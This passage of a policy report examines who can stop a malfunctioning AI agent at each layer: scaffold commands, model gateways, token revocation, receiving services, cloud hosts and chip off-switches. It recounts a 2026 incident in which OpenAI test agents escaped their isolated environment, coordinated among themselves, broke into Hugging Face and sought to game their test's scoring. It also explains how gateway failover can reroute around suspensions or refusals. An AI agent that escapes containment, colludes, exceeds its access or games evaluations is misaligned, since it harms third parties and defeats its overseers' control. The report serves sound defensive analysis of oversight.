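A proper pause keeps the agent's state without this risk of a surprise restart. *Interrupting and Resuming an Agent*, from Golem, a platform for running agents, describes one. Golem's interrupt command stops an agent immediately and preserves its state, and the agent accepts no new work until someone resumes it. In the meantime, an operator can inspect what the agent was doing. Hermes's "/pause" also holds new work, but it lets current work finish, so it would be a poor choice for an agent that is already sending wrong invoices.

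### What the maintainers can reach

All these commands are for the operator. OpenClaw keeps its approval rules in a database that the operator controls, and it enforces them on the machine that runs the commands. This requires no connection to the maintainers and gives them no access to a running copy. If they found a bug that made agents send wrong invoices, they could publish a fix and a warning, but they could not halt the invented firm's copy and might not know it existed.

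A new version can still change how the software behaves on machines the maintainers have never seen. Before version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw did not tie the approvals it saved to a directory when a user chose "always allow". After an upgrade, those approvals no longer work and the user has to give them again. The maintainers thus withdrew a whole class of permissions, but only from operators who upgraded. OpenClaw and Hermes both have an update command, and an operator who never runs it keeps the old behaviour.

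Automatic updates would let the maintainers disable a dangerous feature in every copy that accepts them. An attacker who took over the project's release system could also send changes to those copies. The operator could switch the updates off.

Maintainers have even less influence over a fork, a separate version that someone else makes from the published code. HanzoBot's *Tool-loop detection* repeats OpenClaw's documentation almost word for word under another product name, so HanzoBot is probably a fork. Its users will get OpenClaw's fixes only if HanzoBot's developers copy them across. A fork can also remove a control. Hermes has no setting that allows the commands on its forbidden list, but anyone who can edit the source code can delete the list, and an open-source licence lets them publish the result.

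ClawCentral's *Sub-agents* describes what appears to be a hosted version of OpenClaw, in which the company runs the software for its customers. ClawCentral can stop a customer's agent because it runs the process, and could do so even if it had written none of the code. A maintainer that hosts its own scaffold can likewise stop the copies it hosts, but not a copy on the invented firm's rented machine.

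Nous Research can cut off model access for some Hermes users, because it also acts as a model provider. Users can buy a plan and credit from the company through the software, and it can cut off those who use that account for their model. A user who has already set up another provider can switch to it with one command. Hermes can also take its start signals for scheduled jobs from a hosted scheduler. Whoever runs the scheduler could withhold those signals, but this would not stop jobs that had already started.

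Telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage to a developer, could show maintainers how many copies still run a faulty version. To stop those copies, maintainers would need a way to send them commands, and the scaffold would need code that obeys those commands. Hermes has a "/debug" command that uploads logs when the user chooses to send them. The logs help find faults afterwards, but they don't give Nous Research a live view of the agent.

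An extension registry offers somewhat more control. OpenClaw's plugins run inside its main process, and OpenClaw treats its registry, ClawHub, as a trusted source. If ClawHub's operators remove a harmful plugin, nobody else can install it from there. Installed copies remain unless the software checks for withdrawn plugins and disables them.

### Should safe defaults be compulsory?

Maintainers influence the most users through the default settings. OpenClaw's maintainers chose a permissive default, which lets the agent run without prompts. *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduced the "auto" mode, acknowledges that this is too blunt to be the only good answer for everyday use, but keeps the default on the principle that the software should protect people "without taking away operator choice." The maintainers may make "auto" the default for more users if it proves useful.

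The case for requiring a safer default depends on most users keeping the settings they are given. This is likely for a personal agent that people install at home, where few will compare five approval modes before they start. An operator who wants "full" could still select it. A safer default is also practical, since Hermes already sends dangerous commands for review on a fresh installation, and Docker's program requires approval for every tool except those that only read information. The user with the deleted inbox had wanted to be asked first. The instruction did not ensure this, but a scaffold that required approval by default probably would have.

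Opponents can reply that any such control lasts only as long as the operator wants it. Someone who means to do harm will turn it off with one command or edit the code, and honest users will do the same if they get too many prompts. OpenClaw's maintainers already describe the mode that asks a person first as "noisy for busy agents." Opponents can also object to placing the duty on a volunteer who publishes a scaffold, since the volunteer may abandon it a year later, can't be on call at night, and can't watch copies on other people's machines. To halt those copies on demand, the volunteer would have to build a remote control into everyone's agent, which attackers would try to seize and people who fork the code would remove.

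The point about volunteers is a good reason not to give maintainers a continuing duty to monitor or halt agents. It is a much weaker objection to a requirement that applies only when they publish a version, because choosing a default takes little work and no access to anyone's machine. Such a requirement would still help even though users can edit the code, since many accidents will happen to people who never changed the settings.

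The effect of a law would depend on which default it required, though. Approval prompts for risky commands would not have stopped the firm's invoices. A stop command that by default also ended background commands and held scheduled jobs would have kept most of the invoices from going out. It interrupts nobody until someone uses it, so operators would have much less reason to switch it off.

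## Gateways, credentials and the services an agent acts on

Someone without access to the invented firm's scaffold may still be able to stop its agent by blocking its model requests at the gateway or revoking the access tokens it needs for emails and payments. The email, code and payments companies can also refuse the agent's requests, whether or not the firm agrees.

### How a gateway cuts off a model or replaces it

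The scaffold sends each model request to the gateway, which picks a provider, adds the firm's API key for it, forwards the request and records the reply. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, lets an operator create a "virtual key" for each agent, with its own budget and rate limit. A virtual key works only at the gateway, so the agent doesn't need the providers' real keys.

If the first model provider revokes the firm's key, the agent can still use the second provider's model. Blocking the agent's virtual key cuts off both models at once, unless someone has left a real key on the rented machine. But holding every key in one place makes gateway packages attractive to attackers.

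A gateway's budget also covers both providers. If each model call costs two cents and the agent makes 20 calls a minute, it spends $24 an hour and uses up a $10 budget in 25 minutes. If the firm instead set a $10 cap at each provider, failover would give the agent another $10 to spend and another 25 minutes. Neither arrangement would protect the 200 queued invoices, because processing them requires no model calls.

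If the first provider returns an error or doesn't answer in time, the gateway usually retries and then fails over, sending the same request to the next model on the operator's list. Each request contains the conversation so far, so the second model can continue from the same step. The agent's emails may change slightly, but the owner gets no other sign that the first provider has cut the agent off.

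Some errors indicate why a request failed. Web services normally return the code 401 for an invalid key, 403 for a forbidden request, 429 for too many requests and a number in the 500s for a server fault. An operator could therefore let the gateway switch models after a 500 and halt after a 401 or 403. But an operator who installs failover wants the agent to keep working, and is likely to choose looser rules. LiteLLM has a separate setting that lets another model answer requests that a provider rejects under its content policy. This setting has legitimate uses, since classifiers block many harmless requests, but it also means that the gateway may send a dangerous request to a competing provider after the first one refuses it.

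Providers have no shared error code that means "suspended for safety, do not reroute". Such a code would be easy to add, and gateways could be set to stop rerouting by default when they receive it. This would help prevent accidental rerouting by operators who set up failover for outages and never considered suspensions, but an operator who wanted to evade a suspension would turn that setting off.

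A company that sells a gateway as a service can block a customer's agent from every model it offers. It also sees the requests to all of those models, while each provider sees only requests to its own models. But like the providers, it relies on the scaffold's reports to learn whether the agent sent an email.

### How tokens expire and how to revoke them

Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth. The firm's owner signs in at the email company and approves a list of permissions, known as scopes. The email company then issues an access token, which the scaffold presents with each action. The company often also issues a longer-lived refresh token, which the scaffold can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires.

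The invented firm's access tokens last an hour, but the agent works all day, so suppose the scaffold also holds refresh tokens. Waiting for the hour to end won't stop the agent, because the scaffold will fetch new access tokens by itself. The owner has to revoke the refresh tokens. Under the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), when the owner revokes a refresh token, a service that can cancel access tokens should also cancel those that came from the same approval. If the owner revokes only an access token, the service may leave the refresh token working.

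How soon revocation takes effect depends on how the receiving service checks a token. Some services look up the token at each use, in their own database or by asking the issuer, so a revoked token fails at the next action. For example, if an agent is emailing 200 invoices and the owner revokes its email token after three minutes, when 60 have been sent, the other 140 fail.

Other services accept self-contained tokens. The issuer signs a short statement of who may do what and until when, and the service checks the signature and the time without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even if the issuer's servers are down. But the service will accept a revoked token until it expires, unless it keeps a list of revoked tokens. If the firm's email token is self-contained and has 40 minutes left, all 140 remaining invoices go out, and any program with a copy of the token could take 800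 actions before it expires.

Shorter token lifetimes limit the damage. With five-minute tokens, the agent could send at most another 100 invoices after the owner revoked the refresh token, so at least 40 would stay unsent. But each token would need twelve renewals an hour instead of one, and an outage at the issuer would stop the agent within minutes. An issuer can also notify services when it cancels someone's access. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, from the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, specifies how to send such notices. It lets a service accept longer-lived tokens and still act on a revocation quickly, but both the issuer and the service have to support it.

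Narrow scopes limit what an agent can do before anyone stops it, and they let the owner stop some of its work without stopping the rest. The invoicing agent needs to send email but not delete it, and to create payment requests but not make payments. If the firm gives it separate tokens for invoicing and code, the owner can revoke one and leave the other working. If the agent uses the owner's login, the email company can't tell the agent from the owner, and changing the password may lock out every other program that relies on it.

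Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It lists long-lived credentials and overly broad access among the familiar weaknesses the agents found. A capable human attacker could have exploited them too, but the agents could try many more paths. Hugging Face's recommendations include short-lived credentials and narrow trust boundaries.

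### What the receiving service can refuse

The email company sees the actual messages and can act without the firm's cooperation. Its simplest control is a rate limit, but most rate limits are too high to catch a small firm's mistakes. Google Workspace, for instance, has long allowed an ordinary account 2,000 messages a day, ten times the firm's queue.

A service that suspects something is wrong can freeze the account. This stops the invoices wherever the scaffold is running and whichever model it uses. However, the owner also loses access to the account, so they can't use it to tell customers to ignore the invoices they have already received.

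Holding a transaction is less drastic, because the service can still release it. A payments company can hold a customer's money for a few days before passing it to the firm, and return it if the invoice turns out to be wrong. An email company could similarly hold automated messages for ten minutes. The first invoice would then leave its servers just as the scaffold submitted the last one, and an owner who noticed within that time could cancel all 200. Login codes and urgent warnings would need an exemption, which a badly configured agent might also use.

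Services can also block automated clients altogether, detecting them by signs such as the network a request comes from, the speed of the requests and details of the browser. An agent that works through a web browser can look much like a person, so blocking will miss some agents and catch some people. It also shuts out agents that are working properly. Researchers have tried halting agents through the content they read, but Lee, Kim and Park (2026) found in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that this was unreliable and also stopped harmless agents.

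The email company often needs to reach the operator even when it can stop the messages itself, because it doesn't know the firm's prices.

### How Hugging Face stopped agents it could not identify

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on how well they could find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, a research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

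METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Around 1,200 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they created. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. OpenAI and Hugging Face had first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

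Activity stopped in stages, and each time something carried on:

| Date | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI took a misused internal software service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| 12 July | Many agents ended at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish | Other agents were still active in Hugging Face's systems |
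| 13 July | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | Some agents kept running at OpenAI without that access |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and stopped the test | Work with related models, which OpenAI shut down over the following days |

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders linked the activity to agents using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

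OpenAI (2026) accurately credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, but METR's reconstruction shows that Hugging Face also had some luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board ended together. All eleven of the agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, since they had not been discussing an approaching limit. The lockout still mattered, because agents got into Hugging Face's private source code on 13 July.

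Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It could do this without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. But the agents were also working from a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company, so Hugging Face needed Modal's help. METR reports that Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out.

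Hugging Face cut off the agents' access but had no way to shut them down. The agents kept running and received a series of errors. METR found that one agent told the others a token was no longer valid, and that another took an error to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Not knowing the source made the investigation harder. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse its records of about 17,600 actions. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender's attack logs from an attacker's requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed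 OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact before either realised that they were investigating the same agents. On 17 July, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents inside its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and seven days after the lockout. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

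OpenAI ran the models, the scaffold and the machines, so once it knew, it could act on every layer, but it still took nine days to find everything it wanted to stop. Within hours, its responders had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that all work with that family of research models had ended. They then found one more version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July.

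Hugging Face's lockout could protect only Hugging Face, and OpenAI later found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. The legal consequences are still in dispute. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the main federal law against computer hacking. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected that California's November lawsuit appears to single it out.

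### Identifying an agent and reaching its operator

Several researchers had already worried that nobody would know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning AI system. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of a system its own identifier, much as each aircraft of a given type has its own registration number. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's safety certifications. They consider identifiers most worthwhile for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting people, both of which the invented firm's agent does.

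*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes identifiers in a proposed set of shared systems outside the agent. One system would tie an agent to a person or company that answers for its actions. Another would give agents' traffic a separate channel, which a service could slow or close without interrupting its human users. The paper also proposes systems for reporting incidents and reversing an agent's actions.

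Suppose the email company had these tools when the firm's invoices started going out. It could see that an agent was sending them, hold that agent's messages and alert the owner at an emergency contact, while the owner's own email kept working. This would be much more precise than freezing the account. But if the owner were asleep, the company would still have to decide by itself how long to hold the messages.

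An emergency contact also gives attackers a new way to interfere with an agent. A rival could pretend to be the email company and ask the firm to halt its agent, so the firm would need a way to verify the request. Identifiers also raise privacy concerns, because a service could use them to track which customers rely on agents and for what. A registry could reduce this problem by revealing the operator only after an incident, though someone would have to judge when an incident had occurred.

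Operators can also leave the identifier out, even if their scaffold attaches one by default. Receiving services can set lower limits for unidentified automated clients or refuse them, which would encourage honest operators to identify their agents and make a missing identifier more suspicious.

Identifiers probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not expect those agents to be on the internet and they used other people's credentials. A working contact between the two companies might have shortened it. METR found that on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might well have treated those requests as routine unwanted traffic, and OpenAI might have ignored a report about them. But only OpenAI could have shut down all the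 agents, and when the companies finally compared evidence, they made the connection within a day.

### What standards bodies did in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on agent identity but has not produced a standard. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper outlining a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project.

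Two NIST blog posts followed. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, made the case in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, turned to design principles in October. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, was still asking in November what the project should cover and whether a demonstration was the best approach. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

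The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is designing a way for automated clients to sign their web requests, so that a website can verify who sent them. Such a signature could show the email company which organisation's software it is dealing with. It would not show whether the invoices are right, or give the company a contact it can reach at night.

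US agencies have moved faster on incidents like the one in July. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists ten voluntary practices. They include shutting down undesired activity, checking containment before agents resume, and coordinating with affected parties. The practices are primarily for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

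The criticism has some force, since Hugging Face had to stop the July attack a week before OpenAI knew it needed to respond. NIST has also acknowledged that the division of responsibility is unclear. In May, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks.

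## Host machines, cloud accounts and data centres

Every scaffold runs on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can stop the scaffold even if it doesn't respond to commands. The hypothetical firm rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with other customers' machines. There are five ways to stop a scaffold at this level.

| Stop | Who can do it | Usual speed | What else goes down |
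|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Anyone with administrator access to the machine, normally the operator | Seconds | Nothing, if they choose the right process |
| Cut the machine's network access | The operator or the cloud company | Seconds | Anything on the machine that needs the network |
| Suspend the virtual machine | The operator or the cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Everything on the machine |
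| Suspend the cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes, once it decides to | Everything the customer runs there |
| Power down the data centre | The company that runs the building | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building |

Ending a process (a running program) is the most precise of these, but it is easy to end the wrong one. If the firm's sending routine runs as a separate process, killing the scaffold won't stop the 200 invoices from going out. Many servers also have a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. It may treat a killed scaffold as a crash and restart it, so the owner should stop the scaffold through the supervisor.

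A firewall rule that blocks outgoing traffic stops emails, payments and model calls. The program keeps running, and the owner can still log in and inspect it. On some clouds, a new rule leaves existing connections open, so a routine that sends all its mail over one connection may keep sending. Blocked invoices stay in the queue, and a routine that keeps retrying will send them once the rule is lifted.

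### Freezing a machine or deleting it

To suspend a virtual machine, the cloud company's software halts it and saves the contents of its memory, so the machine can later continue from the same point. An ordinary shutdown keeps the disk but loses the memory. Deletion removes the machine, often along with its disk.

Suppose the firm's owner acts after three minutes, when 60 invoices have gone out and 140 are waiting. If the owner freezes the machine, an investigator can still copy its memory, which holds the queue, the agent's latest exchanges with the model, the access tokens and any malicious code that was never saved to disk. If the owner deletes the machine instead, the firm has to work out what happened from other companies' records, starting with the email account's sent folder.

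When a frozen machine resumes, it will go on to invoice 61 unless someone has first blocked its network access. The saved memory file also contains working credentials, so the owner should revoke them and restrict who can open it.

When a cloud company suspends a customer, it may shut down and delete the customer's systems rather than freeze them. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down the running workloads and cuts off the customer's access. After nine months it marks the project for deletion, which takes about another 30 days, though it deletes some stored data much sooner. Cloud companies can also delete systems they should have kept. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how this happened to UniSuper, a pension fund with 615,000 members. A legal order to "shut down" with no further detail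 would let the company that receives it choose between freezing and deleting.

### What a cloud company knows and when it acts

A cloud company generally doesn't inspect what its customers run. In its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

A cloud company can learn a good deal about a customer's work from the outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the data that cloud companies already collect for billing and fraud detection, including hardware type, hours of chip use, power draw and network traffic. Classifiers using such data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

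A cloud company can learn very little about an agent's host from these signals. The firm's machine has no specialised AI chips and spends most of its time sending text over the internet, much like an online shop's server. The cloud company might notice frequent connections to a model provider, but many ordinary apps make those too, so it could not tell that the machine runs an agent, let alone that the agent has the prices wrong.

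Cloud companies therefore act mainly on other signs of trouble. Google Cloud sends abuse notices for problems such as leaked credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. It expects the customer to fix the problem at once and may suspend the project if they don't. The notice arrives by email, which is a weakness if an agent manages the customer's inbox. Google recommends naming a contact specifically for suspension notices.

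AWS's contract lets it act faster. It may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity poses a security risk to anyone, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. It can also end the agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which seems to cover informal requests as well as orders. These terms are broad enough to cover the firm's agent, but somebody would have to report it to AWS first. The terms also permit AWS to act without requiring it to, so a customer of the firm who received a wrong invoice could not use them to make AWS suspend the firm.

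### The suspension of Railway

In May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. Railway's incident report, by Khanduri and De Arkland, gives the timeline. Railway's monitoring raised an alarm at 22:10 UTC on 19 May, and nine minutes later its engineers found that Google had suspended the account. Railway filed an emergency ticket at 22:22. Google restored access at 22:29, but the machines stayed off and their disks stayed inaccessible. Railway resolved the last problems at 07:58 the next morning.

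InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway had done nothing to cause the suspension. An automated process at Google suspended several accounts without warning, and Railway's three million users lost service. If Google had meant to stop a single agent belonging to one of Railway's customers, suspending Railway's account would have done the same damage. Railway could have stopped that agent much more precisely, so an order to stop it should go to Railway.

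According to webhosting.today (2026), the software that Railway hosted on AWS or on its own hardware kept running all night, but customers could not reach it because the connection depended on Google Cloud. An agent mostly makes outgoing connections. If those still worked, an agent on one of the AWS machines could have kept sending invoices while its owner could not log in to Railway's dashboard to stop it.

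### The agent's machine and the model's data centre

Stopping the firm's rented machine doesn't affect the model, which runs on other computers, usually in another company's data centre and possibly in another country. Suppose the firm's machine is in Ireland, its first model provider uses a data centre in Virginia and its second uses one in Japan. An Irish order to freeze the rented machine would stop the agent but leave both models running for other customers. A US order to close the Virginia data centre could cut off thousands of unrelated customers without stopping the agent, because the firm's gateway would send its next request to Japan.

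An order to one of these companies does not bind the others. If an American company owns the Irish machine, US authorities may be able to put pressure on the company through its head office, even though the machine is in Ireland.

The host is also much easier to move than the model. A commercial model needs racks of expensive chips, but a scaffold can run on a home computer, as it did for the OpenClaw user who ran to a Mac mini to save an inbox. With a recent backup, the firm could probably restart its agent at another cloud company within an hour. Ansari considers jurisdiction the main limit on account suspensions, because a customer can move to a less regulated country, and no cloud company controls a machine in the customer's own office. Stopping the host therefore works well for accidents, where the operator wants the agent to stop, but poorly against an operator who wants to keep it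 running.

### Copies in several regions

On 15 July 2026, a three-millisecond dip in the power supply to one of Google's European sites led to a cooling failure that interrupted three services for almost 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Large companies run copies of their systems in several places to keep them working through such failures. Those copies would also keep running if one building were ordered to close.

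If the authorities closed two of a model provider's five equal data centres, each running at 60% of capacity, the provider could still handle all its work by running the other three at 100%. Closing a third would force it to turn some requests away, but it might still serve the firm's agent. The authorities would do better to approach the provider, which can withdraw a model everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June.

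A small operator can have the same kind of redundancy. Suppose the firm keeps a second copy of its scaffold in another region, ready to start if the first stops responding. Freezing the first machine would start the second copy. If someone later unfreezes the first machine, both copies may work through the same queue, and customers could get the same invoice twice.

Copies in different regions often still share one account, so the cloud company can stop them all by suspending that account. If they are spread across several companies, no single suspension stops them all. After the outage, Railway promised to make its service less dependent on Google Cloud and to run its control systems on both AWS and its own hardware. This should protect its customers from another mistaken suspension, but it will also make a justified suspension less effective.

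Perez argues for a public emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level. An amendment proposed in Britain would let ministers close data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Such a power could help against a dangerous model that exists in only one place, such as an unreleased model under test. It would be far too broad a response to a misbehaving business agent, since the same data centre may hold a hospital's or bank's records.

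### Off-switches in AI chips

Some researchers would put the switch inside AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block performs some simple operation that the chip needs, such as directing data one way or the other, but only while it has a usage allowance:

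1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

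To switch off a chip, the authoriser withholds its next licence. Petrie chose this approach because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The switch is slow, though, because Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate chips. With a two-day licence, a chip at full load could keep serving the firm's agent for up to two days after the authoriser refused to renew, which is enough time for 57,600 actions at 20 a minute.

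Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common accelerator. Ansari suspects that protection against tampering would make the blocks larger. In a review of 20 hardware controls, Ansari rates account suspension as deployable now but says embedded off-switches still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started when the review appeared in April 2026, enough chips would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest.

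A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that turning off a whole chip also halts any harmless work on it. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, they found that restricting its memory system could slow some model calculations by up to 80%. At a fifth of the normal speed, a two-second reply from the model would take ten seconds, and the firm's agent would drop from 20 actions a minute to at most 6. This assumes that the provider doesn't move the agent's requests to another chip.

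NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, opposes off-switches of any kind. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. In answer to this concern, Petrie would require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use the signing keys. That makes theft harder, but Petrie accepts that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips for good. Ansari expects stronger resistance from countries that import chips, because they would not want a foreign government to be able to turn the chips off.

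The US Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where advanced AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a cosponsor, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft bill avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves throttling to a later study.

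Even a perfect chip switch would be of little use against the firm's agent. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, as in a secret project to train a dangerous model. The firm's rented machine has no AI accelerator. The accelerators that process the agent's requests belong to the model providers and serve many customers, so switching them off would cut off all of them without stopping the queued invoices from going out.

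## Who holds the records needed for an audit

The email company can stop all the hypothetical firm's invoices, but its records don't show where the wrong prices came from. The model provider may have a copy of the exchange in which the prices went wrong, though it can't stop the 200 queued invoices. Similarly, in July Hugging Face locked out the agents that broke into its systems, but METR needed transcripts held by OpenAI to work out what the agents were trying to achieve.

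### What each layer records

| Layer | What its records usually contain | What they usually lack | Who decides how long to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Prompts, replies, results of safety classifiers | Independent evidence that an action succeeded | The model provider, within its contract |
| Gateway | Which model answered, tokens used, cost, errors | Actions that need no model call | Whoever runs the gateway |
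| Scaffold | The conversation, tool calls, results, sometimes approvals | What other programs on the machine did | The operator |
| Receiving service | Sign-ins, messages sent, code changes, payments | The instruction behind an action | The company that runs the service |
| Host | Running programs, network connections, logins | The content of encrypted traffic | The operator, and the cloud company for its own records |

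The scaffold usually has the fullest record. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes a transcript of the conversation and the agent's tool calls. Each entry has an identifier and a link to its parent, so an investigator can work back from an invoice to the message that led to it. OpenClaw stores the transcript on the firm's rented machine, so deleting the machine deletes the transcript. OpenClaw's cleanup command removes transcripts after a period the operator sets. A separate setting covers the history of scheduled jobs, so the firm could lose the record of the run that sent the invoices and still have the conversation that set up the invoicing.

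Host logs can cover activity that the scaffold missed. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, logs every attempted network connection and whether it was allowed, according to NVIDIA's *Which open source tool streams real time logs*. Such a log could show that the machine contacted the email company at 9:03, but not what price was in the message. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes a tool that observes both model traffic and system activity from outside the agent, but someone then has to work out which of the agent's tasks each event belongs to.

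Services that receive an agent's work mostly see the results. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' work on GitHub, notes that each session leaves two records: the proposed code change and a log of how the agent produced it. GitHub has both when the agent runs on its platform. The invented firm's agent runs elsewhere, so the firm's code repository receives only the change.

### How long model providers keep requests

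By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, according to its *Your data*. Some features store conversations until the customer deletes them. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of these logs, but OpenAI must approve it and can withdraw it for particular models to investigate severe risks.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API customers' data within 30 days, with exceptions. If its classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its rules, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that, by default, the company keeps no prompts or replies except those for its Fable and Mythos models, which it requires to be kept for 30 days. If the firm's agent used another,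 cheaper Claude model, Anthropic might have no record of the prompts or replies even the next morning.

These periods are short for a billing dispute. If a customer notices a wrong invoice after six weeks, the provider will probably have deleted its copy of the logs, and a wrong price is unlikely to trigger a classifier and extend the period. Providers keep these logs mainly to enforce their own rules, so the firm may not get a copy even if one exists. If the firm bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, any retained data would stay with AWS, and an investigator would have to request it from AWS.

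### Tracing one wrong invoice

Suppose a customer has paid $900 for work that should have cost $90.

| Question | Where to look | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the invoice? | The owner's message in the transcript | The operator, and perhaps the model provider |
| What did the model request? | The tool request, with its recipient and amount | The operator, and perhaps the model provider |
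| Did anyone approve it? | The scaffold's approval record, if it keeps one | The operator |
| Did it go out? | The sending routine's log and the email account's log | The operator and the email company |
| Did the customer pay? | The transaction record | The payments company |

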